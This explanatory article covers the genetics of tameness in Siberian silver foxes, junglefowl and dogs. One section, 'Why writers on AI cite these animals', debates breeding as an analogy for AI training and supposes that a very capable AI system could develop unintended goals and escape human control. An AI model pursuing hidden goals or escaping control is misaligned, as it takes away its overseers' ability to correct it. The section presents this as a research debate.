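# The genetics of tameness in dogs and foxes, and what selection changed

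## The fox breeding experiment and the question it is used to answer

Domestic animals tolerate people, and some seek them out, while their wild relatives keep away. Dogs, the oldest case, descend from wolves that began to live alongside humans at least 15,000 years ago, and a dog will usually approach a person where a wolf would leave. Nobody recorded how that change came about, so biologists have to infer it from living animals. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes*, a study of gene activity in fox brains, used foxes because comparing a domestic animal with its free-living ancestor cannot separate inherited differences from those produced by surroundings and experience.

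The fox experiment creates the difference under controlled conditions instead. Since 1959, researchers at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, Siberia, have bred silver foxes, a dark-coated variant of the red fox (*Vulpes vulpes*), choosing the parents of each generation only by how they react to people. The descendants whine for attention and lick experimenters' hands. How selection produced this behaviour is less clear. It may have changed what the foxes want, or mainly removed the fear that kept their ancestors at the back of the cage.

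### How Belyaev and Trut bred the foxes

The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev thought that early herders and hunters, whatever they wanted from an animal, first had to pick individuals that would not attack or flee. He also suspected that selection for tameness would produce other domestic traits, such as floppy ears and patchy coats. Dugatkin and Trut (2017), in *How to Tame a Fox (and Build a Dog)*, date his pilot study to 1952, when genetics was a dangerous subject in the Soviet Union. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had led a political campaign against it, and Belyaev had lost a post in Moscow in 1948 because of his views. The full experiment began in 1959. Lyudmila Trut joined as a young researcher, ran the work day to day, and led it after Belyaev died in 1985.

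The founding stock was 130 foxes, 100 of them female, and most came from an Estonian fur farm (Trut 1999, *Early Canid Domestication*). In the early test, which Trut describes in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, she put on gloves two inches thick, walked up to each cage, stood by it, opened the door and placed a stick inside. Most foxes attacked or cowered. A few watched without reacting, and she bred from those.

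In the later, more elaborate procedure, an experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month until it was six or seven months old. Each time, the experimenter offered the pup food by hand while trying to stroke and handle it, once in its cage and once in an enclosure where it could go to the person or to another pup. The team assigned each fox to a class at sexual maturity. Class III foxes fled or bit when handled, Class II foxes let a person pet them but showed no friendly response, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation, the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for pups that whimpered to attract attention and sniffed and licked people as dogs do.

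Selection was severe. Trut reports that typically no more than 4 or 5 percent of males and about 20 percent of females became parents, while Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, says the tamest 10 percent overall were bred. Nobody trained the foxes, which lived in cages, alone from the age of three months, and had only brief, rationed contact with people. Elite foxes made up 2 percent of the tame population in the sixth generation, 18 percent of pups in the tenth and 35 percent in the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and some 45,000 foxes, they made up 70 to 80 percent.

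The institute later added a line bred for aggression towards people, and it also kept farm-bred foxes without selecting them for behaviour. A difference between tame and aggressive foxes could come from a change in either line, so the unselected foxes are needed to show which one changed.

### Tolerating people and seeking them

*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* collects definitions of "tameness" that range from reduced fear and reduced aggression to a generally weaker response to stress. Increased sociability has also been proposed. For the fox experiment, it is useful to distinguish passive from active tameness. A passively tame animal tolerates a human's approach and touch without fleeing or attacking, while an actively tame one is motivated to approach the human and seeks contact.

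The foxes became passively tame first. Trut recalls that the calm animals of the first few generations seemed to tolerate people rather than enjoy them. In the fourth and fifth generations, pups that could barely walk wagged their tails as she approached, and the contact-seeking elite appeared in the sixth. From then on, foxes scored higher for seeking contact, so the rise of the elite from 2 percent to over 70 percent is a response to direct selection for active tameness. The first appearance of contact-seeking is harder to interpret, because the test with the stick had favored foxes that stayed calm.

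Two explanations fit the experiment's results. Selection may have brought together gene variants that create an attraction to humans. Or foxes may always have had the social motives that pups show towards their mothers and littermates, and fear kept them from directing those motives at people. Trut's data on development make the second explanation plausible. Ordinary farm pups first show fear of unfamiliar things at about six weeks, and pups of the tame line at nine weeks or later. This delay gives tame-line pups more time to bond with whoever is near, and it requires no new attraction to humans.

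### Heritability and drift

Trut's team estimated that about 35 percent of the variation in the foxes' defensive response to an experimenter was genetic. This is an estimate of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is due to genetic differences. The other 65 percent came from everything else, including rearing, accident and errors of scoring. Heritability matters to a breeder because of a simple rule, the breeder's equation:

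R = h² × S

Here S is how far the chosen parents' average is above the average of their generation, h² is the heritability, and R is how far the offspring's average rises. If a breeder keeps the top 10 percent on a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, the parents average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a heritability of 0.35, the next generation's average rises by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. After six generations the average would be 3.7 standard deviations above the founders' mean, a level that roughly one founder in ten thousand would have reached. Behaviour that no one saw among 130 founders could therefore appear in the sixth generation without any new mutations. The real response was probably smaller, since selection reduces variation, but the calculation helps explain why the change was so fast.

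Chance also changes a small population through genetic drift, in which gene variants become more or less common depending on which animals happen to breed and which variants they happen to pass on. Suppose two lines each have the genetic equivalent of 50 randomly breeding animals, and a variant starts at 50 percent in both. After 40 generations without selection, the two frequencies will typically differ by about 40 percentage points. Trut's team brought in foxes from commercial farms to limit inbreeding, which slows drift, but in the late 1990s a lack of money forced the institute to cut the breeding herd from 700 to 100. Drift cannot plausibly explain why the line bred for tameness grew steadily tamer over decades. But it can easily produce genetic differences between the lines that have nothing to do with behaviour, and anyone looking for the genes behind tameness has to distinguish these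 from the differences that selection produced.

### Separating inheritance from upbringing

Even with a heritability of 35 percent within one population, the difference between two populations may not be genetic. Tame vixens might make their pups calm by the way they raise them. To test this, the Novosibirsk team swapped newborns between tame and aggressive mothers, a method called cross-fostering. Simpson (2020) reports in *Fear and Foxes* that the pups behaved like their genetic parents rather than their foster mothers.

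Cross-fostering does not control for effects before birth, when a stressed mother's hormones can affect her pups. Trut and Belyaev therefore also transferred embryos between pairs of females, one tame and one aggressive, about a week into pregnancy. They did this in both directions. A fox's uterus has two branches, or horns, and Trut replaced the embryos in one horn of the recipient with embryos from the donor, so that each recipient carried both her own pups and another vixen's. Coat colour, which is inherited, identified each pup's genetic mother at birth.

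Trut describes one aggressive mother raising transplanted tame pups alongside her own. When a person stood at the cage door, the tame pups, barely able to walk, rushed to it wagging their tails. The mother growled at them, seized them by the neck and threw them back into the nest. Her own pups growled at the person and retreated. Trut writes that the team saw this pattern repeatedly.

This is good evidence that the lines differ genetically, because littermates shared a womb for seven weeks and then a mother and a cage. It is weaker as a measurement, because neither of Trut's two accounts gives the number of litters or pups, or the spread of their scores, and whoever recorded a pup's behaviour could see the coat colour that revealed its parentage. Because every pup grew up on the same farm, the result shows that genes account for the difference between the lines under farm conditions, but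 even a larger sample could not show how either line would behave after a different upbringing.

Some support comes from outside Siberia. The review *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* summarises a comparison between the offspring of foxes from a line selected for tameness for more than 30 generations (12 to 19 animals, depending on the test) and ordinary Finnish farm foxes (9 or 10). The selected line scored higher on tests of fearfulness and contact-seeking, and ate more willingly in front of a person. Hybrids between the two (8 to 13) were intermediate, as expected if many genes each contribute a little.

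### Where the founders came from

The foxes that founded the Siberian breeding experiment were farm animals, although the popular story says that ten generations of breeding turned wild foxes into pets. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the stock to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton had their first breeding pair by 1883 and founded a fox farm with two pairs four years later. Most captive foxes then would not breed, and females often ate their young, so captivity alone must have favoured animals that could bear it. Photographs from 1922 show Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, feeding farm foxes and holding one in his arms. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. Mitochondrial DNA, which passes down the maternal line, also links the experiment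 to Canada. In 24 of the Siberian foxes, it contained only haplotypes (sets of neighbouring DNA variants inherited together) of Canadian origin.

Belyaev said accurately that his founders came from fur farms, but he called his unselected foxes "wild controls", and Dugatkin still writes that the experiment started from what amounted to wild foxes. Trut had stated in 1999 that the founders were already tamer than their wild relatives, though she also remembers most of the early animals as ferociously aggressive. According to *Human Social Evolution*, the stock had been bred in captivity for decades, yet most of the foxes reacted to a gloved hand with fear or aggression. A few were calmer and more curious, and the experiment needed these. Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev selected on standing variation, meaning variants that the population already carried. They compare the case with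 a dog-breeding study that began with nervous animals and changed their descendants' behaviour within three generations. When Belyaev tried the same thing with river otters from the wild, few would breed, and by Trut's count only 8 of 50 contributed to the next generation.

More broadly, Lord and colleagues challenge the "domestication syndrome", the idea that selection for tameness alone produces floppy ears, white patches, curled tails and other such traits. To attribute a trait to this selection, they require that it appear or rise sharply when selection begins, that it be more common in the selected population, and that tamer animals within that population be more likely to have it. No trait in the fox experiment met all three conditions. Most of this critique concerns anatomy, but the behaviour scores may also have been biased. Belyaev's team knew which physical traits they hoped to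 see and could see them while scoring the animals, so a white patch might have raised a fox's score.

Trut's group and the archaeologist Melinda Zeder each questioned the argument in letters to the same journal. Lord, Larson and Karlsson responded in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* (2020), calling domestication syndrome an attractive hypothesis that needs evidence. In the comment *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues defended a small core of shared traits but conceded that there is little evidence of a common genetic cause. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, where they accepted only increased tameness as universal and added that it is universal because biologists define domestication by it.

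The behavioural result still holds. Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes carry inherited differences in social development, and they recommend using the lines to find genes that shape behaviour. However, the founders' history changes how the result should be described. Some farm foxes were already friendly to people before 1959, and selection made this rare disposition common and then extreme.

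### Why writers on AI cite these animals

Animal breeding entered the debate about artificial intelligence as a rival to the analogy with natural selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the natural selection analogy for AI training in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception. By the same logic, a system that developers train towards some goal may end up with quite different goals that only happened to serve the intended one during training.

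Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because nobody was steering it. Developers are more like breeders, since they can choose what they train on and can look for, and test, cases where the intended goal and its substitutes would lead to different behaviour. If people had bred humans for friendliness and for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, Christiano thinks the result would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of present human behaviour. He finds it plausible that the process would keep working far beyond human ability if careful and friendly breeders were in charge throughout. He also argues that docility is an easier target than devotion to a precise and complicated goal. He presents all of these conclusions as tentative.

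Others who reply to the book argue that breeding aligned dogs with people. They say that, compared with wolves, dogs have lower baseline cortisol (a stress hormone), smaller adrenal glands (which release it) and a strong response of the hormone oxytocin to human faces. But an animal that had only become less afraid of people would also have low cortisol and small adrenal glands. Only the oxytocin response, if it is real and wolves lack it, would suggest an attraction to people.

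Yudkowsky's answer starts from human evolution. Selection optimised hard for one thing and produced creatures with hundreds of smaller goals, none of which was that thing, and he expects the same of any method that resembles current AI training. On this view, a breeder who selects for docile behaviour gets whatever mixture of drives produces docile behaviour in the pen. A related worry is that selection constrains only what the selector or test can detect. A tiger's prey distinguish orange from green poorly, so selection for concealment left tigers bright orange to any animal that can see the difference. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs got the faces they wanted but also breathing trouble, even though they started with dogs, whose range of variation is fairly well known.

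The objection that seems hardest to answer is that good behaviour may not carry over to new circumstances. A farm fox or a pet dog behaves well when it has few options. A very capable AI system might come to have vastly more, including escaping human control, and no one can convincingly rehearse that situation beforehand. Christiano replies that overseers can raise the system's abilities in small steps, with help at each stage from systems nearly as able. Gradient descent, the standard training method, also differs from breeding because it involves no population and no culling. It directly adjusts a single network's internal numbers, which gives finer control than breeding but makes any inference from foxes less secure.

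### Deep and shallow change

The appeal to dogs and foxes rests on the biological premise that breeding changed the animals' motives. Here, a change is deep if it alters what an animal seeks and persists across different rearing conditions, people and situations. It is shallow if it alters how easily fear or aggression arises but leaves the animal's other motives unchanged. Three questions distinguish deep changes from shallow ones.

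The experiment is used to answer whether selection for tameness made foxes seek human contact or only made them less afraid of people. Approaching a person is not enough to settle this, since a hungry, unafraid animal will also approach someone who brings food. Better evidence would be a fox that works for human contact when no food is on offer, or prefers a person to another fox. The tame foxes' other motives seem intact in at least one respect, as Trut describes pups in a group snarling fiercely at one another while competing for the handler's attention.

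There are some suggestive anecdotes about whether the change holds across rearing and situations. Several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days and all came back, though the farm was also where the food was. In 1974 Trut moved into a house with Pushinka, a tame vixen of about the fifteenth generation, who came to wait for her at the door. One evening that July, Pushinka charged at a night guard she did not know and barked at him until Trut spoke to him calmly. Trut took this as proof of doglike loyalty, but it also shows an elite fox being friendly to the person she lived with and hostile to a stranger.

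Tameness might fade as an animal ages, or over generations once breeders stop selecting for it. Lord and colleagues mention an early report from the farm that discusses foxes growing more fearful with age, so researchers need to measure whether tameness lasts for life.

The number of genes involved does not answer these questions. Hundreds of variants of small effect could together do no more than raise the threshold for fear, while the loss of one short stretch of human chromosome 7 causes Williams-Beuren syndrome, in which people are often strikingly drawn to strangers. Knowing what a gene does in general does not help much either. SorCS1, a candidate from the fox genome, is linked to how connections between nerve cells change with learning, but an animal could use that process to learn that people are harmless or that they are worth seeking out.

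## What differs in the genomes of tame and aggressive foxes

Geneticists can look for the DNA that affects the foxes' behaviour by comparing the genomes of the lines, or by crossing the lines and seeing which pieces of chromosome the friendlier grandchildren inherit. Comparing genomes covers all the DNA but also picks up every difference left by drift. Crosses link DNA to behaviour, but they can only narrow its location to long stretches of chromosome. The best-known result, the link between tameness and the gene SorCS1, came from combining the two methods.

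### Scanning the three populations

Until 2018 researchers had no sequenced fox genome and had to use the dog's, as Quinn explains in *Sequenced fox genome hints at genetic basis of behavior*. A team led by Anna Kukekova of the University of Illinois assembled one from the blood of a male fox with an aggressive mother and a tame father. It then sequenced ten foxes from each of the tame, aggressive and unselected populations, choosing animals that shared no parents or grandparents. The genomes of these 30 foxes varied at about 8.5 million single-letter positions.

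Selection leaves a trace even when nobody knows which gene matters. Breeders who keep choosing foxes with a useful variant also choose the DNA on either side of it, and after enough generations most of the population carries the same stretch. Kukekova's team looked for such loss of variation in 9,151 windows, each 500,000 letters long, and measured it with a quantity called pooled heterozygosity:

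Hp = 2 × M × m / (M + m)²

M is the number of times the sequencing machine read the more common variant, summed over every variable position in the window, and m is the same sum for the rarer variant. Hp is 0.5 if the two are equally common, 0.18 if the more common one makes up 90 percent of reads, and 0 if the rarer one has disappeared. The team also calculated the fixation index, F_ST, for each pair of populations. F_ST is near 0 where two populations have the same variants at the same frequencies and reaches 1 where each has only its own variants.

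Variation was unusually low in 96 windows in the tame foxes, 60 in the aggressive foxes and 14 in the unselected ones, and none of the tame line's windows overlapped with the others. F_ST passed the team's cut-off in 275 windows between tame and aggressive foxes, 106 between tame and unselected foxes, and one between aggressive and unselected foxes. The lines' different histories make it hard to tell from these counts whether selection changed the tame line far more than the aggressive one. Selection for tameness began about a decade earlier, and in the 1990s the institute added 70 unselected foxes to the aggressive line to rebuild its numbers, which made the aggressive and unselected foxes more alike.

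Drift also removes variation. To estimate how much it could remove without selection, the team simulated populations of 120 to 960 foxes, most often 240, breeding for 50 generations. To set the Hp cut-off, they shuffled the sequencing data among positions 10,000 times and kept only windows with less variation than almost any in the shuffled genomes. They estimated that fewer than one window per population would pass by chance. That estimate is probably too low, because shuffling breaks up haplotypes, whereas drift can remove a whole haplotype at once.

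Merging neighbouring windows gave 103 regions containing 971 identified genes. Among genes with known activity patterns, 82 percent of those in the regions were active in the brain, the same proportion as in the whole genome. A higher proportion might be expected if selection on behaviour had produced most of the regions. The team also found no excess of genes for any of five neurotransmitter systems, including serotonin and dopamine. The regions do contain 13 genes associated with autism and 13 with bipolar disorder, but a list of 971 genes will include some of almost any kind. Kukekova told Quinn that she was surprised to find a match with the Williams-Beuren region in the aggressive foxes and not in the tame ones.

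The lack of an excess is only weak evidence against selection, because a region can span dozens of genes even if selection acted on only one of them, and most genes are active in the brain. But it does mean that a gene's presence in one of the 103 regions is little evidence that it affects behaviour.

### Crossing the lines

When a tame fox mates with an aggressive one, each pup receives one set of chromosomes from each line. When these pups produce eggs and sperm, their paired chromosomes exchange segments, so the next generation inherits a patchwork. At any place on the chromosomes, about a quarter of these second-generation foxes have two copies from the tame line, a quarter have two from the aggressive line, and half have one of each. Researchers score every fox's behaviour and then check at each place whether the score depends on which copies the fox inherited. A stretch of chromosome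 where the score does depend on them is called a quantitative trait locus, or QTL.

Crossing tame and aggressive foxes and comparing their grandchildren avoids much of the problem of genetic drift. A variant that became common in the tame line by chance and does not affect behaviour should be equally common in aggressive and friendly grandchildren, unless it lies close to one that does.

Nelson, Temnykh and colleagues (2017), in *Genetics of Interactive Behavior in Silver Foxes (Vulpes vulpes)*, bred 537 second-generation foxes and recorded 98 behaviours in a four-step test. An experimenter stood by the closed cage for a minute, held the door open for a minute, reached towards the fox for a minute, then shut the door and stayed for another minute. They condensed the 98 behaviours with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of traits that capture most of the variation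 among animals. They found eight QTL, some only suggestive, and three pairs of locations where the effect of one depended on the other.

The QTL for one step of the test overlapped little with those for the next. If selection had only reduced a single general fear of people, one might expect the same locations to matter whether the person was standing still, reaching in or leaving. The result therefore hints at something more complicated, but it is weak evidence, because a study of 537 animals can easily detect a location with a small effect at one step and miss it at another.

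In earlier crosses, Kukekova's group had found that average behaviour changed linearly with the proportion of tame ancestry, but individual locations in the genome had less consistent effects. For example, the tame line's variant on chromosome 12 had opposite effects in two sets of hybrids on where in the cage an observer could first touch the fox, apparently because the hybrids' parents differed elsewhere in the genome.

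Of the 103 regions from the genome scan, 30 overlap with QTL from these crosses. The QTL are broad and cover about 20 percent of the genome, so some overlap would be expected by chance. The team counted by window and found that 228 of 555, or 41 percent, fell inside a QTL. They calculated a probability of less than one in 10,000 that this much overlap would occur by chance. But windows in the same region are not independent, and one region on chromosome 8 supplied 61 of the 228. When counted by region, the overlap is 29 percent, which is much closer to the 20 percent of the genome that the QTL cover. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* offers some further support. It compared the tame and aggressive lines at 48,294 positions and found 68 with clearly different allele frequencies, including three inside a QTL on chromosome 14.

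### SorCS1 and the last minute of the test

Kukekova's team followed up one of the 30 overlapping regions in detail. It is on chromosome 15 and covers part of the gene SorCS1, whose protein helps move other proteins, including AMPA receptors and neurexins, to their places in a nerve cell. AMPA receptors respond to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger, and their number at a synapse (a junction between nerve cells) changes with learning. Neurexins help connect the two sides of the synapse.

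The QTL at this location is associated with behavior in the final minute of the test, after the experimenter has shut the door. High-scoring foxes keep seeking attention, while low-scoring foxes stay away. To find out whether SorCS1 was responsible, the team genotyped 25 markers across five million letters of DNA in 64 tame foxes, 70 aggressive foxes and the same 537 second-generation foxes. They then compared second-generation foxes that had inherited two copies of the same haplotype. The table lists the main haplotypes at the gene and in the stretch on one side of it, using the team's labels.

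| Haplotype | Position | Frequency in tame line | Frequency in aggressive line | Second-generation foxes with two copies | Their mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| olv | at SorCS1 | 61% | 0% | 50 | 0.07 |
| trq | at SorCS1 | 7% | 47% | 15 | −0.29 |
| lav | at SorCS1 | 2% | 37% | 40 | −0.55 |
| yl | beside SorCS1 | 40% | 0% | 26 | −0.39 |
| re | beside SorCS1 | 19% | 33% | 35 | −0.14 |
| gr | beside SorCS1 | 20% | 31% | 37 | −0.03 |

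The 61 percent is a share of chromosomes, but Science News, in *The first detailed map of red foxes' DNA may reveal domestication secrets*, reported it as the share of tame foxes that had this version of the gene. If tame foxes mate at random with respect to the gene, about 85 percent have at least one copy of this version and 37 percent have two.

Foxes with two copies of olv scored higher than foxes with two copies of lav (P = 0.014 after correction for multiple comparisons), and no other pair of haplotypes at the gene differed significantly. The two means differ by 0.62, and the variances are 0.95 and 1.06. If scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen fox from the olv group would outscore one from the lav group about two times in three. Across the second generation, the QTL explains 2.85 percent of the variation in this score.

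Even this estimate may be too high, because the team tested the haplotypes in the same foxes that had revealed the QTL, and an effect noticed because it looks large in one sample tends to be smaller in the next. The haplotype test narrows down where the effect lies but does not independently confirm that it exists.

A difference in a haplotype's frequency between the lines doesn't show that it affects behaviour. The yl haplotype has a frequency of 40 percent in the tame line and is absent from the aggressive line, so it looks like a good candidate from that comparison alone. But it had no significant effect in the cross, and foxes with two copies scored slightly lower than those with the haplotypes that are more common in the aggressive line. It may have spread by drift, or because it was on the same chromosomes as a variant that breeders were favouring.

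It is also unclear what SorCS1 changes, if its effect is real. Kukekova told Science News that the gene determined whether foxes wanted to interact with people "or never wanted to come close or see you again", a stronger claim than an effect of 2.85 percent can support. Her description does show that foxes are scored on a single scale from seeking contact to avoiding it. A fox could score higher because people attract it more, or because it recovers faster from having a hand thrust into its cage a minute earlier. The first would be a deeper change, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

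As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the haplotype test in a new fox cross, or an experiment that altered SorCS1 in foxes to see whether their behaviour changed. Other samples from the Novosibirsk lines show the same difference in frequency at the gene, but because they come from the same two breeding histories, they add no new evidence about its effect.

The closest follow-up is a study of dogs. In *Identification of SORCS1 as a candidate gene associated with canine behavioral traits*, Omi, Udagawa and colleagues (2026) compared 65 dogs that had passed guide-dog training in Japan with 95 that had failed. Of the dogs that passed, 54 percent had at least one copy of a particular SORCS1 variant, against 22 percent of those that failed. The association held after adjustment for sex, breed and family. It also held among 114 Labradors alone, where each copy multiplied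 the odds of passing by 4.7 (plausible range 1.2 to 19). This makes it more believable that the gene affects canine behaviour in some way. But trainers judge guide dogs on anxiety, aggression, distractibility and much else, so passing is a poor measure of wanting human company. Omi and colleagues also did not test what the variant does in the brain.

### Gene activity in the brain

Foxes can also differ in how active their genes are. Kukekova, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Sequence comparison of prefrontal cortical brain transcriptome*, measured gene activity in the brains of one tame and one aggressive fox and found at least a twofold difference in 335 genes. With only one animal from each line, they could not separate differences between the lines from differences between individuals.

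In *Genomic responses to selection for tame/aggressive behaviors in the silver fox*, Wang, Pipes and colleagues (2018) compared gene activity in the brains of 12 tame and 12 aggressive males, about 18 months old and raised under the same conditions. Of about 12,800 genes, 146 differed in activity between the lines in the prefrontal cortex, which takes part in learning and decisions, and 33 differed in the basal forebrain, which takes part in arousal and attention. These included genes for serotonin and glutamate signalling. SorCS1 was equally active in both lines, so any effect it has must come from a change in the protein itself, or from activity at another age or in another part of the brain.

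No gene in the dopamine receptor pathway differed significantly. Dopamine helps drive the pursuit of rewards, so a difference there would have been evidence that tame foxes find people more rewarding. The lack of one is not good evidence against that idea, because twelve animals per line is too few to detect small changes and neither tissue sample included the midbrain cells that make dopamine.

Gene activity also responds to experience, so some of the 146 differences may be results of the foxes' behaviour rather than causes of it. By 18 months, a fox that greets its keeper every morning has had different experiences from one that backs away snarling, even if their cages are identical. Wang and colleagues also did not measure gene activity in the brains of unselected foxes, so their results don't show which line changed. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes*,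 an earlier study that compared selected with unselected foxes, found only small differences. Unexpectedly, many of these were in genes related to heme, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin.

The DNA results from the same 24 animals are easier to interpret, because Wang and colleagues had a better way of allowing for drift. They used the institute's pedigrees of 6,670 tame and 1,863 aggressive foxes to simulate variants being inherited at random, and measured how far the two lines would diverge by chance alone. Of about 31,000 variable positions within genes, 295 differed between the lines by more than chance was likely to produce in the simulations. Six of the 295 were in SorCS1. Another was in GRM3, a gene for a glutamate receptor, where about 70 percent of the tame line's copies carry a variant that the team did not find in aggressive or unselected foxes. This suggests a change in the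 tame line, but it doesn't show what the variant does.

### One tame line and one aggressive line

The institute bred only one tame line and one aggressive line. If it had bred five tame lines from the same founders, a variant that became common in all five would be hard to attribute to chance. With a single line, researchers must use simulations to estimate how much genetic drift could have changed the frequencies of variants.

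Comparing the two lines also cannot match a difference in DNA to a difference in behaviour, because the lines differ at thousands of places and nearly all foxes in the tame line are tame. A study of mice, *Selective breeding and selection mapping using a novel wild-derived heterogeneous stock*, makes a similar criticism of genome scans of domestic animals in general, which have seldom measured behaviour. Crosses can separate traits that a comparison cannot. *The taming of the neural crest* describes a cross between rats bred for tameness and rats bred for aggression for more than 60 generations. The QTL for tameness and those for white patches of fur were in different places, so in these rats the patches were not a by-product of the genes for tameness.

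Guerrero-Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues (2025), in *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci*, applied the same approach to the wild ancestor of the chicken. Starting from two zoo populations, breeders selected one line for high fear of humans and another for low fear over eight generations. Four birds from each line then founded a cross between the two lines. In the fear test, a person approached a bird in an arena in stages for three minutes and finally tried to touch it. The observer scored the bird's fear from 1 to 5.

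Among 159 birds from the cross, the team found 14 QTL for fear of humans, of which two were significant and 12 only suggestive. Eight of the 14 lay close to QTL for the size of the brain or its parts, and six of those eight each explained less than 2 percent of the variation in fear. Three of the eight also lay near QTL for how strongly chicks startled at a flash of light, which suggests that selection against fear of humans may partly have acted on fearfulness in general. However, the team detected 30 QTL for the startle response, so some would fall near the others by chance. The cross was also too small to show whether neighbouring QTL reflect one gene with several effects or several genes close together.

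The junglefowl and fox results both include many locations, mostly with small effects. The junglefowl test measured fear but not attraction, so a bird that ignored the person and a bird that wanted to be stroked could both have scored 1. The junglefowl are therefore a case in which selection on fear alone involved many genes.

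## Dogs, wolves and the Williams-Beuren region

In *Structural variants in genes associated with human Williams-Beuren syndrome underlie stereotypical hypersociability* (2017), vonHoldt, Shuldiner and colleagues proposed a simpler genetic history for dogs than the fox and junglefowl results suggest. They argued that selection may have acted on a few neighbouring genes with large effects, and that these genes contribute to hypersociability, an unusually strong drive to seek social contact. If they are right, dogs offer the best genetic evidence of a deep change, because the genes would alter what a dog seeks as well as what it fears. Much of their argument depends on a comparison with Williams-Beuren syndrome in humans.

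### A human deletion that increases sociability

People with Williams-Beuren syndrome lack a piece of one of their two copies of chromosome 7. According to *WBSCR Locus*, a review by Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues (2025), the missing piece is about 1.5 million DNA letters long and contains 24 genes in 95 percent of cases. In another 4 percent, it is 1.8 million letters long and contains two more genes. Similar repeated sequences lie on either side of the region. When eggs or sperm form, chromosomes sometimes line up at the wrong repeat, and one of them loses the region. Estimates of the deletion's frequency range from 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 20,000 births.

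The second chromosome is intact, so these people have one working copy of each gene instead of two. Losing one copy of ELN, which encodes the elastic protein elastin, narrows the large arteries, but the behavioural symptoms are harder to assign to genes. People with the syndrome are often highly sociable and unusually unafraid of strangers, but they also have intellectual disability, particular trouble with spatial tasks, and often generalised anxiety. Those who are anxious in general but still approach strangers have not simply become less fearful, though the syndrome could remove their fear of unfamiliar people in particular.

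The leading candidate gene for the sociability is GTF2I, whose protein controls the activity of other genes. People whose deletion spares only GTF2I are not hypersociable, according to the review *The sociability spectrum*. *Transposons in the Williams–Beuren Syndrome Critical Region are Associated with Social Behavior* (Gnanadesikan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes supporting experiments in mice. Deleting the gene from one class of nerve cells in the forebrain made mice more sociable and more anxious, and reduced the myelin that insulates their nerve fibres. Drugs that restored myelin or improved nerve conduction reversed the change in behaviour. In people, an extra copy of the region has roughly the opposite effect on sociability, with autism among its symptoms, so sociability seems to depend on the number of working copies.

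### From a genome scan to four variants

The link to dogs came from a general comparison of dog and wolf DNA published in 2010 by vonHoldt and other researchers. They examined more than 48,000 single-letter variants in dogs from 85 breeds and in 92 grey wolves, and found one of the largest differences at the gene WBSCR17. The gene's association with Williams-Beuren syndrome led vonHoldt to ask whether changes there had made dogs more social than wolves, according to Science News' *These genes may be why dogs are so friendly*.

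A genetic difference between breed dogs and wolves may have arisen after domestication, since most breeds are only a few centuries old. The geneticist Amanda Pendleton and her team scanned the genomes of 43 free-breeding village dogs instead. She told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that many genes from earlier scans were "not associated with being a dog but with being a breed dog".

For the 2017 study, vonHoldt's team tested 18 dogs and 10 wolves that people had socialised. In one test the animal could solve a puzzle while a person was present. In the other, observers recorded how long it stayed near a familiar person or a stranger. The team derived three scores from these tests:

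- attentional bias to social stimuli, from the time spent looking at the person rather than at something non-social
- hypersociability, from the time spent close to people
- social interest in strangers, from the time spent close to an unfamiliar person

Wolves usually solved the puzzle quickly, while dogs gave much of their attention to the person, according to three of the researchers in TheScienceBreaker's *Survival of the friendliest*. BioTechniques' *How dogs became so friendly* reports that the dogs also stayed close to both familiar people and strangers for longer than the wolves did.

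The team then examined about five million letters of dog chromosome 6 that correspond to the human region and its surroundings. Dogs do not have the human deletion, and their genes there are intact. The team found 89 structural variants, which are pieces of DNA that some animals have and others lack, or have in a different arrangement. They could compare these variants with behaviour scores for 16 dogs and 8 wolves, and four of the variants were associated with the scores. All four involve transposable elements, pieces of DNA that can copy or move themselves into new places in the genome.

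Accounts differ over which genes contain the four variants. The 2017 abstract names GTF2I and its relative GTF2IRD1, and the researchers' popular summary adds WBSCR17. Later papers from the group, which use the same labels, put two variants in WBSCR17, one in GTF2I and one in or near POM121. The variants' positions fit the later version better. The fourth is 1.2 million letters from the one in GTF2I, so it is unlikely to be in GTF2IRD1, which is close to GTF2I in humans.

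Only one of the four variants is in a gene that people with Williams-Beuren syndrome usually lose, which weakens the comparison with the human syndrome. WBSCR17, now called GALNT17, was named after the Williams-Beuren region, but Shepelev and colleagues place it outside the common deletion. POM121 is also outside the deleted stretch of 24 genes.

The insertion in GTF2I is much more common in wolves than in dogs, and vonHoldt's team associated it with lower sociability. This contradicts the popular account that insertions made dogs friendly. Cells rarely remove this type of insertion cleanly, so dogs probably inherited a version of the gene that lacked it and already existed among wolves.

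### Twenty-four animals from two populations

Dogs and wolves differ at many places in their genomes, and any variant that separates them will also be associated with sociability, whether or not it affects behaviour. Suppose that differences between the two species account for half of the variation in a sociability score and half of the variation in a variant that has no effect on behaviour. The score and the variant will then have a correlation of about 0.5 (√0.5 × √0.5), which in a sample of 24 animals has a P value of about 0.01. The risk of such a misleading association is greater than usual here because the team chose the region for its differences between dogs and wolves.

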